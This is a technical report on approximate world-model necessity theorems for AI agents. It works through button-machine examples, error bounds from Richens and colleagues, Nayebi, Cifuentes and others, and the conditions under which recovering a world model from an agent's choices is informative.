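# What approximate world-model and structure theorems could establish about frontier AI models

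## What a necessity theorem claims and what an approximate version adds

In control theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a thermostat or a chess program. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an agent can act competently without a model of its surroundings. Necessity theorems are attempts to settle parts of that disagreement by proof. They have the form "any system that performs this well on these tasks must have this structure". The structure is most often a world model, an approximation of how the environment responds to each action.

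Such theorems matter for frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, because measuring what these systems can do is much easier than finding out how they do it. Training sets their numerical weights, and no engineer writes down what each weight is for. If a certain kind of competence required a certain internal structure, a test of that competence would also be evidence of the structure. But trained models make mistakes, and the older theorems cover only agents that make none. Newer theorems allow for mistakes. Whether they are informative about a large trained model depends on how tight the bounds are, how many tasks the agent has to be good at, and how often it may fail.

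### Sufficiency and necessity

A world model is sufficient for acting well if an agent that has one can use it to choose good actions. It is necessary if no agent can act well without one. The sufficiency claim is old and fairly uncontroversial. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that classical results in control theory and reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions) show that one can build an optimal controller from a world model. They don't settle whether some other controller does equally well without one.

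Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recall Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can react to what is in front of it without keeping an internal copy. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that researchers in Artificial Life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. The claim that an agent needs a world model is therefore substantive, and it is false for many easy tasks, so a necessity theorem has to specify which tasks it covers.

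### A machine with two buttons

For example, an agent might face a machine with two buttons, A and B, and a lamp. After each press, the lamp shows green if the button worked and red if it did not. Button A works with probability 0.7 and button B with probability 0.4, whatever happened before. Nobody tells the agent these numbers.

This is a small controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states (green, red), a set of actions (press A, press B) and the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The description includes no reward, so green is no better than red until someone sets a goal. Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities stay fixed over time and that the agent can get from any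 state to any other. The machine meets all of these conditions. It has only two unknown numbers, and $p$ will stand for the chance that A works.

A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal. "Green on the next press" is a goal, and "green on each of the next ten presses" is a goal made of ten sub-goals. The goal depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. Two goals can also be joined with "or", so that achieving either is enough.

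To measure how well an agent does, Richens and colleagues compare it with the best possible agent on the same goal. The failure rate $\delta$ is the smallest number for which

$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible agent achieves it})$$

holds for every goal in the family. For "green on the next press" the best chance is 0.7. An agent that presses B has a chance of 0.4, which falls short by a fraction of $1-0.4/0.7\approx 0.43$, so its failure rate over any family containing this goal is at least 0.43.

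The failure rate $\delta$ is measured relative to the best achievable performance. For the goal of ten greens in a row, the best policy is to press A every time, which succeeds with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. An agent that follows this policy misses the goal about 97% of the time, yet its failure rate is zero. Calculating $\delta$ from a benchmark score therefore requires the best achievable score, which people seldom know for real tasks.

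Average regret is the same relative shortfall, averaged over a distribution of goals instead of bounded for each one. Suppose an agent faces a hundred equally weighted goals, performs optimally on 95 of them and always fails the other five. Its average regret is 0.05, but its failure rate is 1, the worst possible value.

Here, a world model is an approximation $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition probabilities, with an error of at most some $\epsilon$. An agent whose estimates are 0.68 for A and 0.45 for B has a world model of the machine with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Some researchers use the term for an internal record of only the present state, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. Richens and colleagues do not use it this way, because a record of the present state does not predict how an action will change that state.

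Most goals tell an observer very little about $p$. An optimal agent with the goal "green on the next press" presses A, from which one learns that A is at least as reliable as B. That fits probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, but it fits 0.99 and 0.98 too, or 0.02 and 0.01. Ten greens in a row is no better, since the agent again just presses A. The proofs get their information from either-or goals, which this report calls diagnostic goals. In Nayebi's version the agent's first press is a bet. Pressing A first commits it to seeing at most five successes in the following ten presses of A, and pressing B first commits it to seeing more than five. With $p=0.7$ the second bet wins about 85% of the time and the first about 15%. On a machine with $p=0.3$ the odds reverse, and the right first press changes with them. An agent that reliably bets well on both machines must respond in some way to the difference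 between them. (The ten in this goal counts attempts, which is how Nayebi uses $n$.)

### The good regulator and the constant policy

These results descend from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. They wrote that their theorem would "change the status of model-making from optional to compulsory". They also proposed it as a foundation for a theoretical neurology, because a brain regulates its owner's survival and so, by their theorem, would have to contain a model of its environment.

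In their set-up, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is zero when one outcome is certain. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a fixed mapping from $S$ to $R$.

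To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. An optimal regulator can't be improved this way, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions for each state therefore simplifies the regulator without changing the outcomes, and makes it a mapping from states to actions.

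This argument does not require the mapping to vary with the state. Suppose we change the button machine so that the weather is the system, button A works in both the cold and the warm, and button B works only in the warm. A regulator that always presses A gets green every time, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. It is also as simple as possible. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather, although its behaviour carries no information about the weather. A second regulator, which presses A in the cold and B in the warm, is also optimal and just as simple by their standard. The theorem does not distinguish between the two, even though an observer could infer the weather from the second regulator's choices.

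The constant policy is the most important defect here, and Richens and colleagues cite it as a reason not to count the theorem as evidence of a world model. The theorem has other defects. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty, which is excellent regulation if the only criterion is low entropy. Erdogan points out in the note *good regulator theorem* (2021) that what Conant and Ashby call a model is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Conant and Ashby themselves conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex".

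The first of two responses, from Virgo and colleagues, is to keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but weaken what counts as a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment which it updates consistently, and they accept that the beliefs may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which holds doors open perfectly well with essentially no internal states, so its model under the theorem never changes.

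The other response is to demand more of the agent. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) supposes that the agent sees some data, chooses what to store, and only then learns which "game" it has to play. If the possible games are rich enough that any two different states of knowledge call for different play in at least one of them, then an agent that plays optimally and stores as little as possible must store exactly the probability distribution over states of the system that its data support. In the button example, suppose the agent watches twenty presses of A and only then learns its goal. It has to remember how many presses worked, but it can forget their order. A constant policy fails here because no single response is right for every goal.

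Nayebi attributes the constant-policy problem to short horizons, remarking that trivial policies can suffice for immediate control but fail once a task demands coordination over several steps. This seems only half right, because always pressing A is optimal when the goal is ten greens in a row, and would still be optimal for a thousand. A constant policy fails when a family of goals has conflicting best answers, as Nayebi's own diagnostic goals do. With such a family, deeper goals make the answers more informative.

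### Selection theorems

Later in 2021, the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth turned this kind of result into a research programme. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) uses its title as the name for any result about which kinds of agent a selection pressure, such as natural selection, neural network training or profit in a market, will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants to derive an agent's "type signature", meaning the components it has, such as goals or a world model, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical or computational system that implements them.

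The best-known selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy that no other strategy beats in every situation is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The equivalence is in behaviour, and any mechanism could produce that behaviour. Necessity theorems, another kind of selection theorem, assume that an agent performs well, however it came to do so, and derive structure from that.

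"Most existing selection theorems focus on optimality", Wentworth wrote in a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). His own repair of the good regulator theorem also requires optimal decisions. He did not expect the most important results to come from theorems of this kind. He hoped for theorems about optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to an agent's parameters only slightly reduce its performance, and robust, meaning that the same holds for small changes to its environment. He reasoned that evolution and network training can only find solutions of roughly this sort.

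### Agents that are only nearly optimal

A theorem about optimal agents applies only if the agent is optimal, and a trained model is not. A nearly optimal agent may nearly have the structure the theorem describes, but that is a separate claim which needs its own proof. The conclusion of an exact theorem can fail with even a slight departure from optimality. If the regulator that always presses A instead presses B by accident once in a thousand times, and the weather is cold half the time, the entropy of the outcome rises only from zero to about 0.006 bits. But the regulator's action is no longer a function of the weather, so the conclusion of the good regulator theorem is false for it. Conant and Ashby proved nothing about how far such a regulator can be from a mapping.

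An approximation-tolerant theorem has to fill that gap. It needs a performance premise that an imperfect agent can meet, a conclusion about structure, and an error bound that connects the two, so that one can put in a level of competence and get out a level of accuracy. Nayebi's first theorem is a convenient specimen. The premise is that the agent's average regret over the diagnostic goals is at most $\bar\delta$. The conclusion is that a fixed formula turns the agent's bets into an estimate of every transition probability. The bound, on the error averaged over all transitions, is

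$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts in each goal, and $t$ and $c$ are constants that depend on how one-sided a bet must be before the proof treats it as clear-cut. At a middling setting $t$ is about 1.73 and $c$ about 0.67. An agent with 5% average regret on goals of a hundred attempts then has an average error of at most $0.173+0.075$, or about 0.25, plus a remainder of order 1/100. Other settings barely improve on this.

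A result like this applies to a given AI model only if the model satisfies its premise. A premise that bounds the failure rate on every goal is hard to satisfy. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent looks only at the current state and is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal at some depth on which the agent does worse. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained in a simulated environment of 20 states failed some goals completely at every depth tested. Premises about average performance are easier to satisfy, but checking one still requires specifying which goals to average over and measuring the agent on them.

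The size of the bound also matters. Someone who has never seen the machine can guess 0.5 for each button and be wrong by at most 0.5, so a bound that only guarantees an error below 0.5 for a button is vacuous. The figure of 0.25 may also add little, because it is an average over transitions. In an environment with many states, most transition probabilities are close to zero, so guessing zero every time may do well on average too.

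Even when a theorem's premises hold and its bound is tight, its conclusion may not concern the structure one cares about. In the fully observed case, Richens and colleagues and Nayebi show that one can compute a world model from the agent's choices, so the choices carry the information. This would be as true of a lookup table holding the right first action for every goal as of a system that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The same limit applies to good regulator theorems. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that such results may help to characterise agent-like behaviour but reveal nothing about structure on their own. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is a recent attempt to learn more about an agent's internals. It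 drops the assumption that the agent receives an explicit label for its task. The agent then has only its own experience to go on, so its memory must contain whatever it needs to know about the environment.

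## How a world model is recovered from an agent's choices

An outsider could recover an agent's world model by giving the agent a series of goals, noting its first action for each, and calculating the transition probabilities from those actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues describe this procedure and bound its error in *General agents need world models*, the conference version of *General agents contain world models*. They see it as completing a set with two older problems, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out how to act from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from an environment and an agent's behaviour, and recovery works out the environment from the goal and the behaviour.

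### The assumptions and the bound

The environment is a finite controlled Markov process with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. It is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state at every step. Its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

Each sub-goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a deadline, which can be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". A composite goal joins one or more sequences of sub-goals with "or", and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ on every composite goal of depth $n$ or less.

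Theorem 1 is that the policy of such an agent then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each transition probability $p$, with

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any $n>1$ and any $\delta<1$. The right-hand side contains $p$, which the outsider does not know. But $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, so the error is at most $\sqrt{1/(2(n-1)(1-\delta))}$ whatever $p$ is.

### A bet on the number of successes

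In one version of the button machine, pressing A while the lamp is red turns it green with probability $p=0.3$. The outsider wants to recover $p$. An attempt is a press of A while the lamp is red, and it succeeds if the lamp is green at the next step. After a success, the agent has to get the lamp back to red before it can make another attempt, but it can take any number of steps and press any buttons to do so.

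The diagnostic goals are all bets on how many of the next $m$ attempts will succeed. For each whole number $k$ from 0 to $m$, there is a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- press A first, and then see at most $k$ successes in $m$ attempts;
- press B first, and then see more than $k$ successes in $m$ attempts.

The opening press is one sub-goal. Each attempt adds two more, one for pressing A on red and one for the colour that follows. A goal of $m$ attempts therefore has depth $n=2m+1$, so a goal of depth 101 contains 50 attempts.

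After the opening press, the agent can't improve its odds and just has to keep making attempts. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, because the environment's probabilities are fixed. In a finite communicating environment, the agent can always follow a policy that returns it to the starting state with probability 1, and a slow return doesn't lower its chance of winning because "eventually" has no time limit. So if $X$ is the number of successes in $m$ attempts, the best possible chance of winning is $P(X\le k)$ after opening with A and $P(X>k)$ after opening with B.

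Only the first button press requires skill. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent could press buttons at random from then on and still do as well as possible.

A good agent opens with B when $k$ is small, because more than $k$ successes is then the more likely result, and with A when $k$ is close to $m$. As $k$ increases, an optimal agent switches from B to A at the median of $X$, which is within one of the mean, $mp$. Dividing the switching point by $m$ therefore gives $p$ to within $1/m$.

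### How far an imperfect agent can misplace the switch

An agent with a failure rate above zero may sometimes bet on the less likely result, but only if the odds are close. Suppose it opens with A. Its chance of success is then at most $P(X\le k)$, and the premise requires this to be at least $1-\delta$ times the chance it would have had with B:

$$P(X\le k)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\bigl(1-P(X\le k)\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(X\le k)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

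The same calculation applies to $P(X>k)$ if the agent opens with B. The threshold is 1/2 for an optimal agent. With $\delta=0.2$ it is 4/9, so the agent may choose a side with a 45% chance of winning but not one with a 40% chance. Even with $\delta=0.9$, the agent can't choose a side whose chance is below 1/11.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which the agent opens with A. Such a $k$ must exist because at $k=m$, B requires more than $m$ successes in $m$ attempts, which is impossible, while A is certain, so an agent with a failure rate below 1 must open with A. Since the agent opens with A at $k^*$, $P(X\le k^*)$ meets the threshold. $P(X\ge k^*)$ meets it too, because the agent opens with B at $k^*-1$ or, if $k^*=0$, because the probability is 1. The switching point $k^*$ therefore can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution of $X$.

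Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a distance. In its one-sided form, the inequality is that a random quantity lands $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and likewise below. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$. If $k^*$ is $t$ standard deviations from the mean, then

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+t^2},\qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad t^2\le\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

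So $k^*$ is within $\sqrt{mp(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of $mp$. Dividing by $m$ and substituting $m=(n-1)/2$ gives the bound in Theorem 1 for the estimate $\hat p=k^*/m$. Richens and colleagues' pseudocode instead returns $(k^*-\tfrac12)/m$, the estimate in their sharper analysis of nearly optimal agents.

The outsider repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state to get the whole transition function. This requires only the agent's opening action for each goal, with no access to its internals. Halving the range of $k$ each time finds a switch among 50 attempts in about six questions, so the outsider doesn't have to try every value. Near its switching point, an agent might open with A at one value of $k$, B at the next and then A again. The method still works, because the two inequalities hold wherever a B is followed by an A.

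The formula correctly gives an error of zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. If A never works, a bet on even one success would lose, so the agent opens with A at $k=0$ and the estimate is exactly 0. If A always works, the agent has to open with B until $k=m$, and the estimate is exactly 1.

### Fifty attempts with p = 0.3

With $p=0.3$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.2$, there are 50 attempts, and on average 15 of them succeed. The bound is

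$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.3\times0.7}{100\times0.8}}=\sqrt{0.00525}\approx0.072.$$

The switch must be within 3.6 attempts of 15, so it could be anywhere from 12 to 18, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.36.

But for a binomial distribution one can calculate the odds of each bet exactly, without Chebyshev's inequality. Near the middle they are:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Opening press that $\delta=0.2$ allows |
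|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.223 | 0.777 | B |
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | B |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | A or B |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | A |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | A |

The agent has a free choice only at $k=14$, so it must switch at 14 or 15. The estimate is therefore 0.28 or 0.30, and the largest possible error is 0.02, less than a third of the published bound. The published bound is looser because its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. An outsider who knows $\delta$ but not $p$ can infer from a switch at 14 that $p$ is between about 0.26 and 0.30.

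The bound is loosest for nearly optimal agents. With $\delta=0$ the formula still gives an error of 0.065, although the estimate from an optimal agent's switch can't be off by more than $1/50$. Richens and colleagues therefore derive a second result for small $\delta$ and large $n$ by replacing Chebyshev's inequality with a normal approximation. The error then scales as $O(\delta/\sqrt n)+O(1/n)$. The $1/n$ term remains even for an optimal agent because the switch is a whole number. The other term comes from the agent's mistakes and also shrinks with depth.

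### Why depth helps more than a low failure rate

In Theorem 1, the depth and the failure rate affect the bound only through the product $(n-1)(1-\delta)$. In the worked case, making the agent perfect would lower the bound from 0.072 to 0.065, while quadrupling the number of attempts with the same agent would halve it to 0.036. An agent that falls 90% short of the best possible performance at depth 1,001 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 101.

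With many attempts, one side of almost every bet is much more likely to win. If A works 30% of the time, the chance of more than 200 successes in 500 attempts is tiny, so even an agent with a very high failure rate must know not to bet on that outcome.

The formula needs the agent's failure rate $\delta$ at the depth in question, counting mistakes of every kind, not just bad bets. Suppose an agent always opens correctly but has a 1% chance during each attempt of getting stuck and never finishing. Over 50 attempts it avoids getting stuck 61% of the time, so its failure rate is 0.39 and its bound (still for $p=0.3$) is 0.083. Over 100 attempts the failure rate is 0.63, and the bound improves slightly to 0.076. Over 500 attempts the failure rate is above 0.99 and the bound worsens to 0.25, even though the agent's opening presses are still perfect and would still reveal $p$ accurately. So one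 can't measure $\delta$ on short goals and then put a large $n$ into the formula. Lu and colleagues' proof that certain suboptimal agents exceed any fixed failure rate at some depth is another reason not to do this.

How depth and failure rate combine also depends on the bets. Lu and colleagues ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. For a perfect agent, this gives a much tighter bound, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.01 over 50 attempts. But neighbouring counts near the middle of the distribution are almost equally likely, so an imperfect agent can choose either over a wide range of $r$, and the part of the bound that comes from $\delta$ doesn't shrink with depth. With $\delta=0.2$ and $p=0.3$, their bound over 50 attempts is 0.086, slightly worse than 0.072.

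### Random choices and hidden states

The tolerance of high failure rates depends on the agent being deterministic. Cifuentes considers an agent that opens with A or B with equal probability whatever the goal, so it wins each bet exactly half the time. Since no agent can do better than always winning, this agent's failure rate on these goals is never above 1/2, but its openings carry no information about $p$.

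He proves that recovery still works for randomising agents if $\delta$ is below 1/2, so the proof gives no guarantee at any depth for a randomising agent with a failure rate of 0.9. With randomising agents, the outsider looks for the point at which A becomes the more probable opening. The error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but the constants are worse, and in the worked case the bound rises from 0.072 to about 0.124.

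Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see the state. His bound holds even for an agent that sees nothing, which he admits is counterintuitive. The bound holds because the goals refer to the true state of the lamp, and after the opening press the agent can win by pressing at random, without finding out that it has won. He notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden dynamics. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment resets between episodes. An outsider can then recreate a situation and query the agent repeatedly to recover a model of how the agent's observations evolve.

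### Immediate goals reveal nothing

In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove a negative result about agents they call myopic, whose goals concern only the state that immediately follows their first action, such as "green on the next press". Even a policy that is optimal for every goal of this kind places no bound on any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

To be optimal on such goals, the agent needs only a list that gives, for each current state and each set of acceptable next states, an action with the highest chance of landing in the set. We can't learn more from its policy than from this list. Any such list is also optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, because every action is then equally good for every immediate goal. This is true whatever the shared transition probabilities are, so the list is compatible with any value of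 $p$.

An agent's choices can be the same across different environments even when no actions are tied, as they all are in this one. Take the original machine, where A turns the lamp green with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4, and add a fault that overrides the buttons 99% of the time and turns the lamp green with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.1, A turns the lamp green with probability 0.106 and B with probability 0.103. If $q$ is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.898 and 0.895. For every $q$, A is strictly better for getting green and B for getting red, just as on the original machine, so the agent makes the same choices.

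Immediate goals fail because they make the agent compare A with B. The diagnostic goals make it compare A working with A failing. At depth 3, the agent can satisfy the goal either by pressing A first and then seeing one attempt at A fail, or by pressing B first and then seeing one attempt at A succeed. An optimal agent's first press reveals whether $p$ is above or below 1/2. However, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the error at this depth is at most 0.5, which guessing 0.5 would also achieve without consulting the agent.

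## When an error bound is informative

The bound of 0.5 at depth 3 is vacuous, a word that learning theorists use for guarantees that are true but exclude nothing of interest. A bound on the error in a transition probability can fall short in three grades:

- It is at least as large as the largest possible error, so every estimate satisfies it.
- It excludes some estimates, but is no smaller than the error of a guess made without consulting the agent.
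- It beats the guess, but is too coarse for what someone wants to do with the world model.

A bound of either of the first two kinds is vacuous. Whether a bound is too coarse depends on the use.

Estimates of a probability lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible error is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For $p=0.5$ that is 0.5, so the bound at depth 3 excludes no estimates, even if the agent is perfect. If a button breaks the machine on 1% of presses, the largest possible error is 0.99. With $\delta=0.5$, the bound at depth 3 is 0.14, which excludes most estimates, but guessing zero would be off by only 0.01.

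How small the errors must be depends on the use. On the original machine, A works with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4, so an outsider who wants to know which button is better needs errors below 0.15. With $\delta=0.5$, a depth of 45 is enough to guarantee that. If B worked with probability 0.69, the outsider would need errors below 0.005 and a depth of about 34,000.

Richens and colleagues do not report these figures or the thresholds below, which are calculated from the formula in Theorem 1. Those for $\delta=0.5$ apply only to deterministic agents, because Cifuentes showed that a randomising agent with that failure rate may reveal nothing.

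### Rare transitions

For a rare transition, zero is a good guess, with an error of exactly $p$. The bound in Theorem 1 is smaller than $p$ only if

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}<p^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n-1>\frac{2(1-p)}{p(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the depth must exceed 397 for $p=0.01$ and about 200,000 for $p=1/50{,}000$. For a perfect agent, the required depths would still be about half as large.

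A goal of depth $n$ contains $m=(n-1)/2$ attempts, so the condition requires the expected number of successes, $mp$, to exceed $(1-p)/(1-\delta)$. For a rare transition and $\delta=0.5$, this threshold is about two. The bound is therefore smaller than the error from guessing zero only if the agent is competent on goals long enough that the transition is expected to succeed about twice.

Even then, the bound only just excludes an estimate of zero. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the depth has to be a hundred times greater, or about 39,600 for $p=0.01$. Richens and colleagues point out that the relative error can be very large when $p$ is small. They conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, only needs to learn a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions. This seems right, but a rare transition can matter most, as with the button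 that breaks the machine.

Always guessing zero also gives a low average error when there are many states. In an environment with $K$ states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so their average is $1/K$, which is also the average error of guessing zero. The average error of 0.25 that Nayebi's theorem allowed in the earlier example is therefore larger than the error from guessing zero in any environment with more than four states.

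### A whole distribution of next states

Planning usually requires the probabilities of all the next states, so the errors in them have to be combined. The standard measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. It is also the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

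Suppose an action has $K$ possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Adding up the bounds from Theorem 1 gives

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^K|\hat p_i-p_i|\ \le\ \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}\ \sum_{i=1}^K\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most $\sqrt{K\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $\sum p_i(1-p_i)=1-\sum p_i^2$, which is at most $1-1/K$. The last sum is therefore at most $\sqrt{K-1}$, and

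$$\text{total variation distance}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

This bound is below 1 only if $n-1$ exceeds $(K-1)/(2(1-\delta))$. With $K=50{,}000$ outcomes and $\delta=0.5$, the depth $n$ must exceed 50,000 before the bound rules anything out. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a depth of about five million.

The bound reaches this size only when all $K$ outcomes are equally likely, and guessing that they are equally likely would then produce no error. A fairer comparison is a distribution in which 25,000 of the 50,000 outcomes are equally likely and the rest never happen. Guessing that all 50,000 are equally likely then gives a distance of 0.5, and the bound in Theorem 1 is smaller than this only at depths above about 100,000.

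Impossible outcomes add nothing to the sum, because the bound is zero when $p=0$. The sum therefore depends on the number of outcomes that can follow a given action, which may be far smaller than the number of states. In Richens and colleagues' 20-state environment, each action could lead to at most five states. With $\delta=0.5$, the bound on total variation distance in this environment is below 1 at any depth above 5.

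### Loose proofs and real ignorance

A bound can be vacuous because the proof is looser than it needs to be or because the agent's choices don't constrain $p$. Theorem 2 showed that the second is true of agents with only immediate goals.

For deeper goals, one can work out how much Chebyshev's inequality inflates the bound. With $\delta=0.5$, the agent can choose a side of a bet only if its chance of winning is at least 1/3, and the inequality then places the switching point within 1.41 standard deviations of the mean. If the number of successes roughly follows a normal distribution, the switching point must be within 0.43 standard deviations, apart from rounding to a whole number. In terms of depth, the error is at most

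$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}\ \text{ as published},\qquad\text{but about}\qquad 0.61\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}\ \text{ with the normal approximation.}$$

So the published bound is about 3.3 times too large. The factor is about eight at $\delta=0.2$ and about 2.4 at $\delta=0.9$. Both the published bound and the sharper one shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, so tightening the bound by a factor of 3.3 reduces the depth needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about 11.

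The normal approximation fails for rare transitions because it needs a goal long enough for many successes. For these, the exact odds show how much an agent's choices can reveal. An agent that always opens with A answers as if $p=0$, because it bets on no successes even when a single one would make it lose. With $\delta=0.5$, the premise allows this as long as the chance of no successes, $(1-p)^m$, is at least 1/3, and requires it if that chance is above 2/3.

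| $p$ | Published bound beats guessing zero above depth | Agent may answer as if $p=0$ up to depth | Agent must answer as if $p=0$ up to depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 21 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 397 | 219 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 3,997 | 2,197 | 811 |
| 1/50,000 | about 200,000 | about 110,000 | about 40,500 |

For $p=0.01$, an agent that meets the premise behaves on all diagnostic goals up to depth 81 exactly as it would if the transition were impossible, so no proof could recover $p$ from those choices. At depth 221, the agent has to switch at exactly one success in 110 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.009. An outsider who knew only $\delta$ could infer that $p$ is between about 0.004 and 0.021. Yet the published error bound at this depth is 0.013, which is worse than the error of 0.01 from guessing zero. At this depth, the proof alone makes the bound uninformative. In every row, though, the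 depth at which the agent's choices become informative is roughly proportional to $1/p$, and improving the constant would not change that.

Other goals may reveal more. Cifuentes has the agent choose between seeing A succeed $r$ times in a row and seeing it fail $s$ times in a row. These goals are much simpler, and for a deterministic agent with $\delta$ below 1/2 the error shrinks as $\log n/n$, faster than $1/\sqrt n$. But they do worse on rare transitions. For $p=0.01$, a perfect agent prefers $s$ failures in a row to a single success until $s$ exceeds 458, and until then the method estimates $p$ as zero. With the original diagnostic goals, a perfect agent stops answering as if $p=0$ after 68 attempts.

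Lu and colleagues compared the published bound with measured errors in a simulated environment of 20 states. On goals of 100 attempts with $\delta=0.01$, the published bound exceeded the average error by about 0.053, while their own bound exceeded it by 0.0035. They call the published bound "too coarse to distinguish between a heuristic and genuine physical mastery". The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two bounds. For 100 attempts, the published bound can't exceed 0.050 for any $p$, so they seem to have entered the number of attempts in the formula as if it were the depth. Their test also keeps a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, and only 7% of transitions passed at this setting. This selection partly explains the small measured error.

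### From one step to many

A world model predicts one step at a time. To predict further ahead, one applies it repeatedly, starting each step from the state it last predicted. This is called a rollout, and small errors can add up along the way.

For the button that breaks the machine on 1% of presses, Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.01 at depth 397 with $\delta=0.5$, so the recovered estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.02. The true chance that the machine survives 100 presses is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. An estimate of 0 implies that it will certainly survive, and an estimate of 0.02 implies a 13% chance.

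Lu and colleagues prove a general limit on this accumulation. If a model's next-state distributions are all within a total variation distance $\Delta$ of the true ones, then the chance of achieving any goal over $T$ steps under a fixed policy differs by at most $T\Delta$ between the model and reality. With $\Delta=0.01$, the limit over ten steps is 0.1, and the model that rules out breakdowns has an error of 0.096. Over 100 steps the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

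Combining this limit with Theorem 1 shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. For an action with two equally likely outcomes and $\delta=0.5$, the error per step is at most $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. An agent that is competent at depth 10,001 therefore yields a model with errors of up to 0.01 per step, which makes the guarantee vacuous for a rollout of 100 steps. The agent itself may still do well on goals much longer than 100 steps, since we assumed it is competent at depth 10,001. The weak guarantee is a problem for anyone who extracts the model for another use. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could help make agents safer, in part because some safety proposals need an accurate model to check plans before an agent carries them out. Checking a long plan would require a far smaller error per step than checking a short one.

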